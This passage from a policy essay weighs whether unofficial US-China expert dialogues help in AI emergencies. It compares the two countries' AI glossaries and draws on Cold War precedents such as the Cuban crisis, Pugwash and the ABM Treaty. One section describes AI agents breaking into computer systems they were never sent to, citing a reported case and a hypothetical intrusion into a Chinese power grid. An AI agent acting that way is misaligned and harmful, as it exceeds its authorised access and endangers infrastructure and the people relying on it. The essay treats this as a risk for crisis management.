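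Politics widens the gap between American and Chinese vocabulary. President Xi called in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable", and Kimmel points out that such words can mean protecting users or protecting domestic technology and national security against foreign threats. Americans could easily think Xi was endorsing their own safety agenda. Tsinghua CISS similarly complains in a commentary that American talk of "existential risks" from "frontier models" presents Silicon Valley's companies as both the danger and the indispensable partners in controlling it.

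The American and Chinese glossaries from the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue allow a closer comparison. The American definitions below come from Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024).

| Term | American glossary | Chinese glossary | A case that divides them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapon | Selects and attacks targets without further human input, even if an operator can override it | Separates "acceptable" weapons from "unacceptable" ones, which are lethal, fully autonomous, unstoppable, indiscriminate and able to evolve | A drone that chooses its own targets but has an off switch |
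| Controllability | The ability to understand and manage what a system decides and produces | Human judgement from research through to use, the power to stop the system, and a human who bears final responsibility | A well-understood system for which nobody is accountable |
| Meaningful human control | Informed decisions, enough information to judge whether an attack is lawful, a tested weapon and trained operators | Not an official military term; taken to mean human confirmation at critical points | An operator who confirms a strike without knowing enough to judge its legality |
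| Loss of control | Humans cannot direct or oversee the system | The system departs from human objectives, or humans cannot oversee it effectively | A faulty system that its operators can still shut down |

These differences could affect what a weapons ban covers and how a warning is understood. China's position is to prohibit the unacceptable weapons and regulate the rest. A ban on that basis would leave out most of what the Pentagon calls autonomous weapons, since few armies would want a weapon they couldn't stop. If Beijing sent a message that "we have lost control of a model", it might mean a system that engineers had already switched off, or one that nobody could switch off. Someone who had read both glossaries would know to ask which it meant. Xiao and colleagues worry that governments may mistake system failures for hostile acts, and a vague message would make that more likely.

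The American glossary has no entry for "incident", although the official channel agreed in September 2026 exists to report AI incidents. Its closest entry, "out of control AI-powered military crisis", would not cover a commercial AI agent that breaks into another company's computers. The Tsinghua text on loss of control uses *shijian*, which can mean any event as well as an incident, so it doesn't establish how serious an event must be before one government should tell the other.

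### How two sides write a glossary

The older model is the National Academy of Sciences' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, from 2008. A committee of the academy had been meeting with the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control for almost 20 years. Even with interpreters and bilingual participants, the two sides found that they understood terms differently. They began discussing a glossary in April 2006. The Chinese team drafted a first list of terms, and the two teams worked on it by email and at joint meetings in Beijing in September 2006 and March 2007. After experts from both countries reviewed the text, the teams settled it in November 2007, about 19 months after they began.

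The US-Chinese nuclear glossary has about 1,000 terms, most of which needed only a translation. Some had one meaning in one language and several possible equivalents in the other, so the teams wrote a common definition and printed it in both. The hardest terms had several meanings within a single language, for example one for soldiers and another for diplomats. The teams often agreed on a translation for these but listed the competing interpretations. Physics Today's *US and Chinese scientists craft nuclear glossary* (2008) identifies "deterrence", "active defense" and "strategic defense" as terms that need precise definition.

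The National Academies credit this work with leading to an official glossary that the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented in 2015 at a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. If that is right, the shared vocabulary took about seven years to pass from the unofficial project into an official document. That is a good result for an unofficial project, although the claim comes from one of the institutions that ran it.

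The AI teams chose parallel glossaries over a joint one, and both versions began with 26 main entries in 2024. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that the teams proposed 20 risk terms in February 2025 and defined nine of them. A tenth term, added in January 2026, brought the American version to 36 entries. Parallel definitions are easier to finish because neither side has to give way, and they record disagreements that a common definition might hide, though readers have to find those disagreements themselves.

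"Loss of control" was among the hardest terms. In the Tsinghua text on it, published in December 2025, the military lawyer Li Qiang begins by acknowledging that Chinese literature had no established definition of the term for AI. Li proposes borrowing two tests from international law and applying them to AI systems instead of armed groups. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds or equips the group and also helps plan its military actions, while "effective control" requires direct orders for the particular act. By analogy, a company could have overall control of an AI agent without having effective control of a break-in the company never ordered.

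For Li, loss of control also includes extremists using AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Many Americans would call that misuse, because the system may be working as its users want.

Translation also introduces errors. Li's Chinese text warns of what extremists could do if nobody manages this knowledge effectively, but the English version says "Without insufficient management", which literally means the opposite. A reader who knows the subject will guess what he meant, but a mistake like this would be serious in an urgent message.

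Even speakers of the same language can misunderstand a glossary. In the American version, an event that permanently harms 20% of the world's population is an existential risk, but many researchers reserve the term for human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

### What would survive a pause

Written vocabulary lasts longest without meetings because it doesn't depend on anyone staying in office or remembering it, but it can become outdated as technology changes. The nuclear teams planned a formal review after a year and regular online updates, and the National Academies report that later work added only a few terms. AI terms become outdated faster. The 2024 Chinese glossary took its examples of deep learning from a 2018 white paper, which lists deep belief networks and restricted Boltzmann machines but not the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots. Neither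 country's glossary has a main entry for language models or AI agents.

A lapsed vocabulary is also quick to repair if the people who developed it are still available. The American team published its nine new definitions in March 2025, a month after the Munich meeting that discussed them. Strangers would need longer, but they could start from the published glossaries. Publishing the definitions is good for safety but weakens the insurance argument, because officials can use them whether or not the dialogue continues. The definitions therefore justify paying for updates, but not for keeping the whole series going.

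Contacts with people who currently have access to government probably fade fastest. Such contacts are easy enough to replace in part, since the International Dialogues on AI Safety had a core of repeat participants within a year of the first meeting. But the signatures on the dialogues' statements don't show whether those participants could get a minister's attention. A participant might gain that access in a month by joining the government, or might never gain it.

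The time personal trust takes to form is the hardest to estimate. Brookings and Tsinghua first met in October 2019 and published glossaries nearly five years later, and the nuclear scientists met for almost 20 years before starting theirs. Neither interval measures how long trust took, because the pandemic disrupted the AI meetings and either pair of teams might have written a glossary sooner if someone had suggested it. Still, strangers from rival states are unlikely to learn to judge each other's honesty reliably in a few months.

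The argument that contacts, trust and shared vocabulary can't be built quickly is therefore strongest for personal trust. During an opening of a year or two, organisers could find suitable experts and update the definitions, but trust might take longer to develop. A new participant could gain some trust sooner if a respected predecessor were still available to introduce and vouch for them.

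## Whether unofficial contacts help in an emergency

In February 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States. The US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, then tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises. Kimmel recalls that the Chinese military did not connect the call, and he warns that an AI hotline could go unused in the same way.

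The call would have been slow even if Beijing had wanted to take it. Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh note in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* that the line needs 48 hours' notice. They add that calls on the separate Beijing-Washington hotline went unanswered in 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and in 2001, after a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The collision killed the Chinese pilot and left 24 Americans in Chinese custody, so Washington had an urgent reason to get through.

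In August 2022, when China suspended military and other talks over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, it left the Defense Telephone Link dormant without formally suspending it. Elmgren and Koh interpret the silence as part of a broader signal of displeasure.

### Would a scientist get an answer?

An official line can fail because it is too slow or because one side does not want to talk. If the line needs 48 hours' notice, a scientist can easily reach the other side faster by text message. It is less clear that she could get around a government's decision to stay silent.

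There is some reason to think that unofficial contacts help in an emergency. If the Chinese defence minister had taken Austin's call, he would have weakened his government's protest. A professor in Beijing can answer a professor in California without doing so, and his government can say it knew nothing about the exchange. The Track II dialogues that Sarah Beran described after Pelosi's visit also suggest that some unofficial contact continued after official contact stopped.

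But nobody was under attack at the time. If his government feared an attack, the professor might well ask permission before replying, and it would have to come from the same leadership that had left the official line unanswered. Even if he replied at once, he couldn't say what the Chinese military intended to do next. A scientist therefore probably has a better chance of getting an answer than a defence secretary, but the answer would be less useful.

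### The Dartmouth Conference in October 1962

The Dartmouth Conference, an unofficial dialogue between prominent American and Soviet citizens, was already meeting when the Cuban missile crisis began. Norman Cousins, editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, told the Boston broadcaster WGBH in 1986 that President Eisenhower had asked him in 1959 to explore the idea. Eisenhower thought that diplomats took fixed positions early because they feared any concession would look weak, whereas private citizens could explore a question and report back if they saw a way forward. The first meeting was held in 1960 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire.

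In October 1962, the American and Soviet participants gathered at Andover, Massachusetts, just as President Kennedy announced on television that Soviet missiles were in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island. According to Cousins, the Americans offered to put the Soviet participants on the next plane home. They said they would stay if the Americans wanted to continue, and the meeting went on all week. This unofficial channel was very well placed for an emergency, since both sides were already in the same building and neither had to decide whether to take a call from the other.

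Cousins called the meeting "a minor clearing house" between the two governments. He said the participants passed a message from Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, to the American side. Pope John XXIII also asked them to find out whether each government would welcome a papal appeal for the Soviet Union to withdraw its ships and the United States to lift the blockade. According to Cousins, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the ships. Kennedy thanked the Pope but replied that the issue was the missiles, and that American forces would destroy them if they were still there at six o'clock on Saturday.

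This is one participant's memory after 24 years, and some of it is wrong. Cousins placed Kennedy's speech on a Sunday, but Kennedy gave it on Monday 22 October. He also remembered hearing of Khrushchev's retreat on the radio close to the Saturday deadline, but Khrushchev announced it on Sunday 28 October. The sources also disagree about who started the exchange with the Pope. Vatican Radio (2012) reported that Kennedy contacted Cousins on 23 October and that Cousins then approached the Vatican. In another version, a priest visiting the conference suggested the appeal and Cousins telephoned the White House about it. All three versions describe Cousins as an intermediary, so he probably did carry some messages, though they may all be based on his own accounts.

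The Pope sent his message to the Soviet embassy in Rome on 24 October and appealed for peace on the radio. That may have given Khrushchev a more dignified way to step back, but the settlement came through officials. The National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022) describes how the president sent his brother Robert to meet the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, on the evening of 27 October. The bargain combined a public American promise not to invade Cuba with the secret removal of American missiles from Turkey, neither of which anyone at Andover could have offered.

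Khrushchev also used a private person who was not at the conference. On 23 October, the philosopher Bertrand Russell sent telegrams to Kennedy and Khrushchev from his home in Wales. He condemned the blockade in his message to Kennedy but did not criticize Moscow in the one to Khrushchev. McMaster University's *your attention might well be directed to the burglars* recounts that Soviet radio broadcast Khrushchev's reply the next day. A leader who wants to send a public signal through a private citizen can pick someone famous, so this kind of help doesn't require years of meetings.

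Andover shows that an unofficial group can keep talking through a nuclear crisis and pass messages quickly. There is no good evidence that those messages changed what either leader did that week, and the official route was open when the leaders needed it.

### Cousins and the test ban

The meeting had more effect afterwards, through Cousins. The Pope wanted the Soviet Union to release Josyf Slipyj, a Ukrainian archbishop it had held since the end of the Second World War. Cousins said he was chosen to carry the request because of the access the Dartmouth series had given him and his role during the crisis. He had already made a similar claim in 1973, according to the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Dartmouth Gives Its Name to US-Soviet Understanding*.

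Before leaving, Cousins asked Kennedy whether he wanted to send a message of his own. According to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, Kennedy asked Cousins to persuade Khrushchev that the administration wanted peaceful relations and a treaty against nuclear tests. Cousins and Khrushchev talked for more than three hours in December 1962. Khrushchev sent Kennedy a long letter on the test ban five days later, and he also released Slipyj.

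Then a misunderstanding about the number of inspections nearly ruined the negotiations. The Americans wanted a yearly quota of inspections on Soviet territory to check for secret underground tests. Khrushchev believed Washington would accept between two and four, and he persuaded the other Soviet leaders to allow two or three. When Kennedy asked for more, Khrushchev felt betrayed.

Part of the confusion came from an informal conversation with a scientist. Dean Rusk, the US secretary of state, recorded Cousins's account of his visit in a note published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*. Khrushchev had sent Cousins to see an intermediary named Zhukov. Zhukov claimed that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had told him two or three inspections would be enough. He said the Soviet leaders now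 felt "hoodwinked". The note gives only Zhukov's side of the conversation with Wiesner, who may have said something more tentative. Either way, the Soviet side had taken one scientist's remark for an American offer.

Wiesner held a government post, so this was not a failure of Track II. But a private scientist could cause the same trouble if the other side believed she was speaking for her government. The government could deny making an offer, but the denial wouldn't help a foreign leader who had already defended the number to his colleagues.

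Cousins helped repair the damage. Kennedy briefed him for 80 minutes and telephoned him the day before he left. In April 1963, Cousins spent six hours with Khrushchev, who accepted that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding" but said that the next move was Kennedy's. Cousins then pressed Kennedy to make a speech offering the Soviet people a new relationship. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, used Cousins's draft for Kennedy's June address at American University. The negotiators in Moscow reached agreement on 25 July.

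Accounts differ on how much of this was due to Cousins. Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, calls his role critical and quotes two members of the administration in support, including Arthur Schlesinger, who thought the State Department would never have proposed the speech. Pietrobon (2016), who drew on newly available documents and secret White House recordings, considers the role important and overlooked, but says that Cousins "played only a small part". American University credits his December visit with breaking the impasse, which is too generous, because the talks were stuck again within weeks.

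Even on a generous reading, Cousins's case is better evidence that unofficial contacts can create diplomatic openings than that they help in an emergency. He had months to work, and both leaders wanted a treaty. The dialogue had made him known in Moscow, but by the spring of 1963 he was carrying messages at Kennedy's request, as a back channel with government backing.

### The Vietnam channel of 1967

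The Pugwash Conferences, which have brought scientists together since 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons, produced a back channel during the Vietnam War between the United States and North Vietnam, which had no diplomatic relations. In June 1967, two Frenchmen, the biologist Herbert Marcovitch and his friend Raymond Aubrac, offered to act as go-betweens through Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor and government consultant. Aubrac was especially valuable because Ho Chi Minh, the North Vietnamese leader, had stayed at his house in France in 1946. Ho received the two men in Hanoi in July 1967.

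In August, Kissinger gave the two intermediaries an offer from Washington. The United States would stop bombing North Vietnam if this would "lead promptly to productive discussions" and if the North Vietnamese would "not take advantage" of the halt, for example by moving more troops south. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, the intermediaries thought the second "if" would sound too conditional in Hanoi and proposed replacing it with "with the understanding that". Kissinger recommended the change, and the State Department accepted it within a day or so.

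This is close to what defenders of unofficial contacts hope for. A friendship more than 20 years old let the Americans reach the top of an enemy government. The intermediaries also understood how the other side would read a sentence, and they improved it before anyone sent it.

The channel still failed. American aircraft heavily bombed North Vietnam within days of the August meetings. Hanoi refused the two Frenchmen visas for a second visit, so they had to deliver the offer to its representative in Paris. He would not meet Kissinger, and the exchange ended in October without talks.

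The raids are one explanation, since few governments would trust an offer to stop bombing from a country that had just bombed them harder. But the terms were probably enough to make the offer fail. *Pentagon Papers Part VI C 3*, part of the Defense Department's secret history of the war, includes a January 1967 message in which North Vietnam demanded an unconditional end to the bombing before the two sides could discuss where and when to meet. The August offer still had conditions, though they were more politely worded.

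The channel survived and reached the people who decided, so it passed two of the hardest tests in the break-even rule. The benefit was still close to zero, because the two governments wanted incompatible things. The raids also affected whether Hanoi believed Aubrac's message, though he had no say over the American air force. Any private messenger faces the same danger. For example, an American scientist might assure Beijing that a cyberattack was an accident, only for the Pentagon to do something threatening the next morning.

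### AI agents in a foreign power grid

An AI emergency would differ from both cases because the governments might not know what had happened. Suppose an American company is testing a group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents break into the control network of a Chinese provincial power grid, and two cities lose electricity. Agents have broken into systems nobody sent them to, as OpenAI's did at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to rented servers in the United States but can't tell who is behind it. The company hasn't noticed, so the US government doesn't know either.

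The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who considers a case much like this. He finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Suppose also that a professor in Beijing and a professor in California have met at six unofficial dialogues and trust each other.

In the first hours, the California professor could help most by reaching the laboratory whose test caused the intrusion. If her colleague in Beijing sent her the addresses of the servers and the times of the intrusion, she could call the heads of security at the five or six companies that can run such agents. The company responsible could then find the test and stop it in minutes. But someone at the grid operator would first have to tell the Beijing professor what happened, and he would have to be willing to send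 the details abroad. In a suspected attack on infrastructure, those details would almost certainly be secret, and he could go to prison for sharing them.

She could also suggest a technical explanation without receiving any secrets. She might say that runaway agents often try many unrelated targets and leave records of pointless actions, whereas a military unit would probably attack the grid directly and conceal its activity. Engineers in China could check their own logs for that pattern. An explanation that the other side can test for itself is especially valuable in an emergency because it requires very little trust.

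A denial requires much more knowledge. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese officials initially think there is a 50% chance that the attack was deliberate. If it was an accident, the California professor would say so 95% of the time. If it was deliberate, she would still call it an accident 60% of the time, because the people behind it would have kept her in the dark. Her denial then lowers the officials' estimate from 50% to 39%. If she has seen the company's records, and a deliberate attacker could fool her only 10% of the time, her denial lowers it to about 10%. She is equally honest in both cases. The difference is how much she has been able to see, and in the first hours she has probably seen nothing.

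If a Chinese company's AI agents had shut down an American hospital, the Beijing professor's denial would be even weaker evidence, because American officials would suspect that his government had told him what to say. If he would call a deliberate attack an accident 90% of the time, his denial would lower their estimate of the probability that the shutdown was deliberate from 50% to 49%.

Only officials can take the most urgent steps in the hours of an emergency. They can tell their armed forces to hold back, speak for their military and intelligence services, and order a company to shut down a system if it won't do so voluntarily. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. An incident affecting a power grid would probably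 qualify.

In the first week, the company has already found the test, and the question is what its records show. The California professor may know more than the State Department for a few days. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. A company's lawyers might advise it to say as little as possible, while one of its engineers talks to an old colleague at a university.

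The two professors could then help their governments understand each other. If Washington reported a "loss of control", the Beijing professor would know to ask what the term meant. The two could agree on which records would distinguish an accident from an attack, and suggest specialists whom both governments would trust to examine those records. The trust built in earlier meetings would be most useful at this stage.

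Unofficial contacts could also do harm. If the California professor said that the company would surely pay for the damage, Beijing might treat this as an offer, as Moscow did with Wiesner's number. Only the American government can make the company hand over records, decide which of them China may see, and promise compensation, and only the Chinese government can decide not to retaliate.

In the following months, scientists could write a joint account of what went wrong and propose rules for testing agents that have internet access. Governments would have to adopt and enforce those rules. Both professors would be useful, but so would many other experts, because there would be time to find them. A standing channel adds the most in the first few days, although it is also hardest to use then.

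### Official dialogues, companies and safety institutes

Several other arrangements could do some of what the professors do. Godek and Elmgren propose a standing official dialogue to set up procedures for reporting incidents, share information about risks routinely, and review incidents afterwards. Its subgroups would include technical officials, people from industry and cybersecurity specialists, which would bring some of the necessary knowledge into a government channel.

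The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, the proposed model for a lasting AI dialogue, has a mixed record. It is more than 25 years old, but the South China Morning Post notes that it was suspended in 2022. VOV World's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety* reports that its working group did not meet between December 2021 and 2024, when talks resumed in Honolulu. The talks were therefore not taking place during the balloon incident. Such talks can still prevent accidents, even if nobody uses them to manage one.

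Elmgren and Koh sensibly conclude from this that civilian agencies should run the AI incident line, because military contacts seem especially vulnerable to political shocks, and that routine exchanges should keep it working between emergencies. The State Department might host the American end with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal agency that tests advanced models. China's foreign ministry and its internet regulator could host the other end in Beijing. Each end would then have diplomats and people who understand the technology.

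The proposed line would carry only factual and technical information, not disputes about who was responsible, which makes it easier for both governments to accept. But in the first hours of the power grid case, the two governments most want to know who was responsible. The line could carry the server addresses and the company's records, which would help, but a statement that the US military had no part in the intrusion might have to go through another channel.

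Companies could act fastest, because they have the records and can stop the agents. If an American laboratory and a Chinese one had each other's emergency numbers, they might resolve a small incident before either government heard about it. The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* describes the private sector as missing from the official plans. The same article reports that three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. An American company's lawyers are unlikely to encourage informal calls to those firms. A company also has a motive to call its own mistake harmless, so someone with less at stake would need to check its claim.

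State AI safety institutes look like the best substitute in principle, because their staff are officials who understand the systems. Paul Triolo told VOA that both governments would probably need dedicated technical staff, who could work through existing safety institutions or new regulators. Both governments would also need domestic rules that make companies report serious incidents, and an agreed threshold for telling the other country about one.

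But the institutes are currently weak or missing. Lee and Hedlin put the American centre's budget at $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China has no comparable specialised central body, and several ministries and regulators share the work. An American official with an urgent technical question might not know which of them to call, but a scientist who had spent years talking to Chinese colleagues might.

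### Redundant or complementary?

There is a fairly strong case that these arrangements make unofficial contacts redundant. Engineers and diplomats at both ends of a line could explain a failure, find the laboratory and speak for their governments, whereas the two professors could do only the first two, and only with luck. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS told The Straits Times an official notification system wouldn't require the two countries to trust each other first, only to accept that they share vulnerabilities. If he is right, the personal trust that unofficial dialogues take so long to build may not be needed in the first hours of an emergency. Sun's centre co-runs one of the main unofficial dialogues, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate what an official line can do without them.

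The official incident channel does not fully exist yet. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that the two governments were still creating it, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026). Brookings doubts that the next phase of official talks can produce a full mechanism for managing crises. Until such a mechanism exists, an unofficial contact may be the only quick technical route, but that would justify keeping it for only a few years.

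A longer-lasting argument is that official arrangements depend on people outside government. Kimmel points out that much of the key expertise is in companies, universities and think tanks, and wants governments to draw on it while keeping the decisions for themselves. The people designing the official line also use unofficial contacts. Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe travelling to China that spring as private researchers to discuss loss of control, and they came back thinking there was a basis for structured talks. An author writing for CISS at Tsinghua has suggested that the official dialogue borrow its risk categories from the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. That would give officials a shared vocabulary, although anyone can read the review without joining a dialogue.

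This kind of help comes before an emergency, and governments could get much of it by hiring or consulting experts at home. But those experts can't provide a backup for when the other side stops answering official calls. A backup is valuable only if it tends to work when the main line fails. Suppose the official line works in 60% of emergencies and the unofficial channel in 30%. If the two fail independently, the unofficial channel provides the only contact in 12% of emergencies (30% of the remaining 40%). But suppose the politics that keep officials from talking usually affect professors too. The unofficial channel might then work in 45% of the emergencies where the official line works and only 7.5% of those where it doesn't. It would still work in 30% of emergencies overall, but would provide the only contact in just 3%.

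The suspensions of 2022 give some evidence on both sides. They spread from military talks to unrelated subjects, but unofficial dialogues continued. Nobody seems to have tested whether a Chinese expert would have answered an urgent question from an American one that August, or could have reached an official willing to listen.

Organisers could test part of this cheaply with an unannounced exercise. An expert on each side would receive a technical question about an imaginary incident and have six hours to get a reply from the other expert and show it to an official in their own country. If most attempts failed when things were calm, there would be little reason to rely on the channel in a crisis. Success would be weaker evidence, because the officials would know that nothing was at stake.

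## Nuclear-era channels that mattered years later

Unofficial contacts have more time to reach decision-makers during diplomatic openings than during emergencies, so if they do reach them, the record of those openings should show it. In four cases from the nuclear era, Americans and Soviets met before their governments were ready to negotiate, or for another purpose, and somebody used the results three to eleven years later. All four are successes of a kind, so they can show how a channel becomes useful but not how often that happens.

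### The argument against missile defence

The Pugwash Conferences are named after the village in Nova Scotia where scientists first met in 1957. The businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for that meeting, which responded to a 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell warning of nuclear war. Before that meeting, American and Soviet scientists had almost no opportunities to discuss nuclear weapons, according to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*. People who defend AI dialogues often cite Pugwash as a precedent. Gardels, for instance, lists the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 among the agreements it influenced.

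Much of the persuading happened in smaller meetings that grew out of the conferences. Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, chaired a group called the Soviet-American Disarmament Study. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' archive guide *RG XXI-B* records that the Ford Foundation began funding the group in 1963 and that it first met with Soviet scientists in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in June 1964. Missile defence was on the agenda.

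Missile defence can increase the damage a country suffers in a war, even though interceptors only shoot down other weapons, because the other side may respond by building more warheads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A believes it must be able to land 100 warheads on country B to deter an attack. If B has no defence, A needs 100 warheads. B then builds interceptors that would stop 60% of incoming warheads. A's planners can't know that figure, so they assume 80% to be safe and build 500 warheads, because 20% of 500 is 100. In a war, 40% of the 500 would get through, so 200 would hit B, twice as many as if it had never built a defence.

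Missile defences can also make it more tempting to strike first. Suppose two countries, A and B, have 500 warheads each, and A could destroy 400 of B's on the ground in a surprise attack. B would have 100 left to fire back. If A also has a defence that stops 80% of them, only 20 arrive. A leader who would never risk being hit by 100 warheads might risk 20 in a bad enough crisis. B's leaders can make the same calculation, so they would have a reason to fire before A does.

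American planning in the 1960s followed the pattern fairly closely. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House official, wrote in 1966 that a very small number of missiles with decoys could probably overwhelm the defences around Moscow. It later emerged that the Soviet system could cope with only six or seven incoming missiles. The US Air Force nevertheless added the defence sites to its war plan as targets for massive nuclear strikes, as Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes.

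### How both sides changed their minds

Soviet scientists did not accept this argument at first. Their armed forces still planned to strike first if an American attack looked imminent, so they were unfamiliar with the idea that each side should protect the other's ability to retaliate. At the Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, the head of the Soviet delegation, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was deeply sceptical. By the end of the year he was more sympathetic, and two Americans who met him before and after thought the informal meetings in between had changed his mind. Rani, who tests the political scientist Matthew Evangelista's history of these contacts, considers this strong evidence that the meetings changed what participants believed. However, the sources on Millionshchikov's views vary.

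The physicist Frank von Hippel, in *Arms Control Physics*, credits Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, with helping to persuade their government. Both were well placed to do so. Millionshchikov was a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, and Guest and colleagues note that Soviet participants in Pugwash generally had closer ties to their government than the Americans had to theirs.

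The group then nearly lost touch. The archive guide dates a follow-up meeting in Moscow to 29 March 1965, but that date must be wrong, because the guide's list of folders shows the Americans still preparing for the meeting on 25 April. In late 1966, Millionshchikov tried to arrange another session on missiles but could not get permission, which he blamed on the escalating war in Vietnam. Approval for a meeting in September 1967 eventually came "from the top", but too late for the Americans to travel. This account comes from an unevaluated intelligence report attached to the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967). According to the report, Millionshchikov also feared Chinese propaganda if Beijing heard about the talks, and the money would come from Pugwash funds, apparently so that the Soviet Academy could keep its distance.

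Doty (1967) explained in a letter to Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, why Moscow had relented. Doty's Soviet contacts had told him that Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had approved the idea. They said official talks probably could not start before the American election of 1968, but private technical talks among scientists could start right away. This is the option argument almost word for word, and it came from the Soviet side. Doty cautioned McNamara that he couldn't be sure how his channel connected to decision-makers in Moscow.

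The letter also gives an example of how contacts are lost. Doty's link to the Pentagon had been John McNaughton, an assistant secretary who died in a plane crash in July 1967, so Doty had to ask McNamara whom he should talk to instead.

Seven Americans met their Soviet counterparts at the House of Scientists in Moscow from 28 to 30 December 1967. They had consulted US officials on 5 December, and *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) records the view that the most useful result would be bringing the Soviet government into official talks. The confidential minutes, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions*, are the best surviving evidence of what such a meeting was like.

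The Soviet hosts put "ways of reducing" missile defences and "keeping them thin" on the agenda, a surprising change from January 1964, when the Soviet delegation had doubted the whole argument. Doty opened by describing a spiral in which each side makes a cautious guess about the other, both overreact, and both end up with more weapons and less security. Alexander Shchukin, a Soviet radio engineer, asked whether missile defence had been the reason for America's new multiple warheads, which let one missile attack several targets. George Rathjens, a defence analyst, said yes. He thought the United States might be overreacting, but it was going ahead anyway.

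The Soviet participants remembered the change of mind differently. The historian Vladimir Khvostov said he was very pleased to hear Americans discuss offensive and defensive weapons together, which he had not heard them do at Udaipur. He said Soviet proposals had always aimed to cut both. Jerome Wiesner, formerly Kennedy's science adviser, replied that in 1964 the Americans had only begun to assess missile defence, and he agreed that the two belonged together. The Americans had therefore changed their position too, accepting that limits on defences would also need limits on offensive missiles, while the Soviets had come to treat defences as part of the arms race.

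The two groups had also found that they used different words for the same idea. Wiesner favoured reducing each arsenal to what he called a minimum deterrent, and had once suggested 100 to 200 rockets for each side. The Soviets called this a "minimum umbrella". They had used the phrase in their proposals for years. Doty complained that nobody had defined it, but Khvostov thought the definition was perfectly clear.

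Vietnam took up much of the second day. Pyotr Kapitsa, a Soviet physicist, called the war a great gulf between the two countries, and Millionshchikov said he personally couldn't imagine an arms agreement while the war might lead to a military confrontation. The scientists had a shared argument by then, but they could do nothing about the war.

### Who used the argument in 1972

The two governments slowly created the opening for arms control. President Johnson pressed Moscow for talks on strategic weapons during his last two years in office, according to the U.S. State Department, but Soviet leaders tied them to settlements in Vietnam and the Middle East. In August 1968, just before the two sides were to announce formal talks, Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969, under President Nixon. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet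 leader, signed the ABM Treaty in May 1972. It allowed each country two missile-defense sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. The two countries reduced this to one site each in 1974.

Two men from the Moscow meeting were on opposite sides of these negotiations. Shchukin joined the Soviet delegation, and Henry Kissinger, as Nixon's national security adviser, ran the private channel to the Soviet ambassador. Nobody who chose the American group in 1967 could have planned for that, because Nixon did not win the presidency until November 1968. A group of seven well-connected people had a fair chance of including a future official, but nobody could have known which member it would be.

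Kissinger may well have learned the argument against missile defence in Washington, where many people were making it. His colleagues also gave less high-minded reasons for wanting the treaty than the scientists did. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* finds that Nixon's top officials valued the treaty because it could limit, if not halt, the Soviet strategic threat.

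The first official talks began nearly six years after Udaipur, and the treaty came eight years after it. The documents show that the argument reached senior Soviet scientists and that the premier's office probably approved their meeting. They also show that several observers sat at the back of the room in December 1967 without joining the discussion. Rani identifies Soviet officials among those who attended. No document shows a scientist persuading Brezhnev or Kosygin, and historians disagree about whether either man needed persuading.

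Doty's group continued through the negotiations, meeting in Moscow in October 1969, Cambridge in September 1970 and Moscow again in July 1972. Its Soviet founders, Artsimovich and Millionshchikov, died in March and May 1973, according to the National Security Archive's notes on the participants. They are the two Soviet scientists whom von Hippel credits, and neither would have lived to see the treaty if it had taken two years longer. After their deaths, the group met twice more and stopped in 1975, and the Ford grant then ran out.

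### A physicist who inherited the contacts

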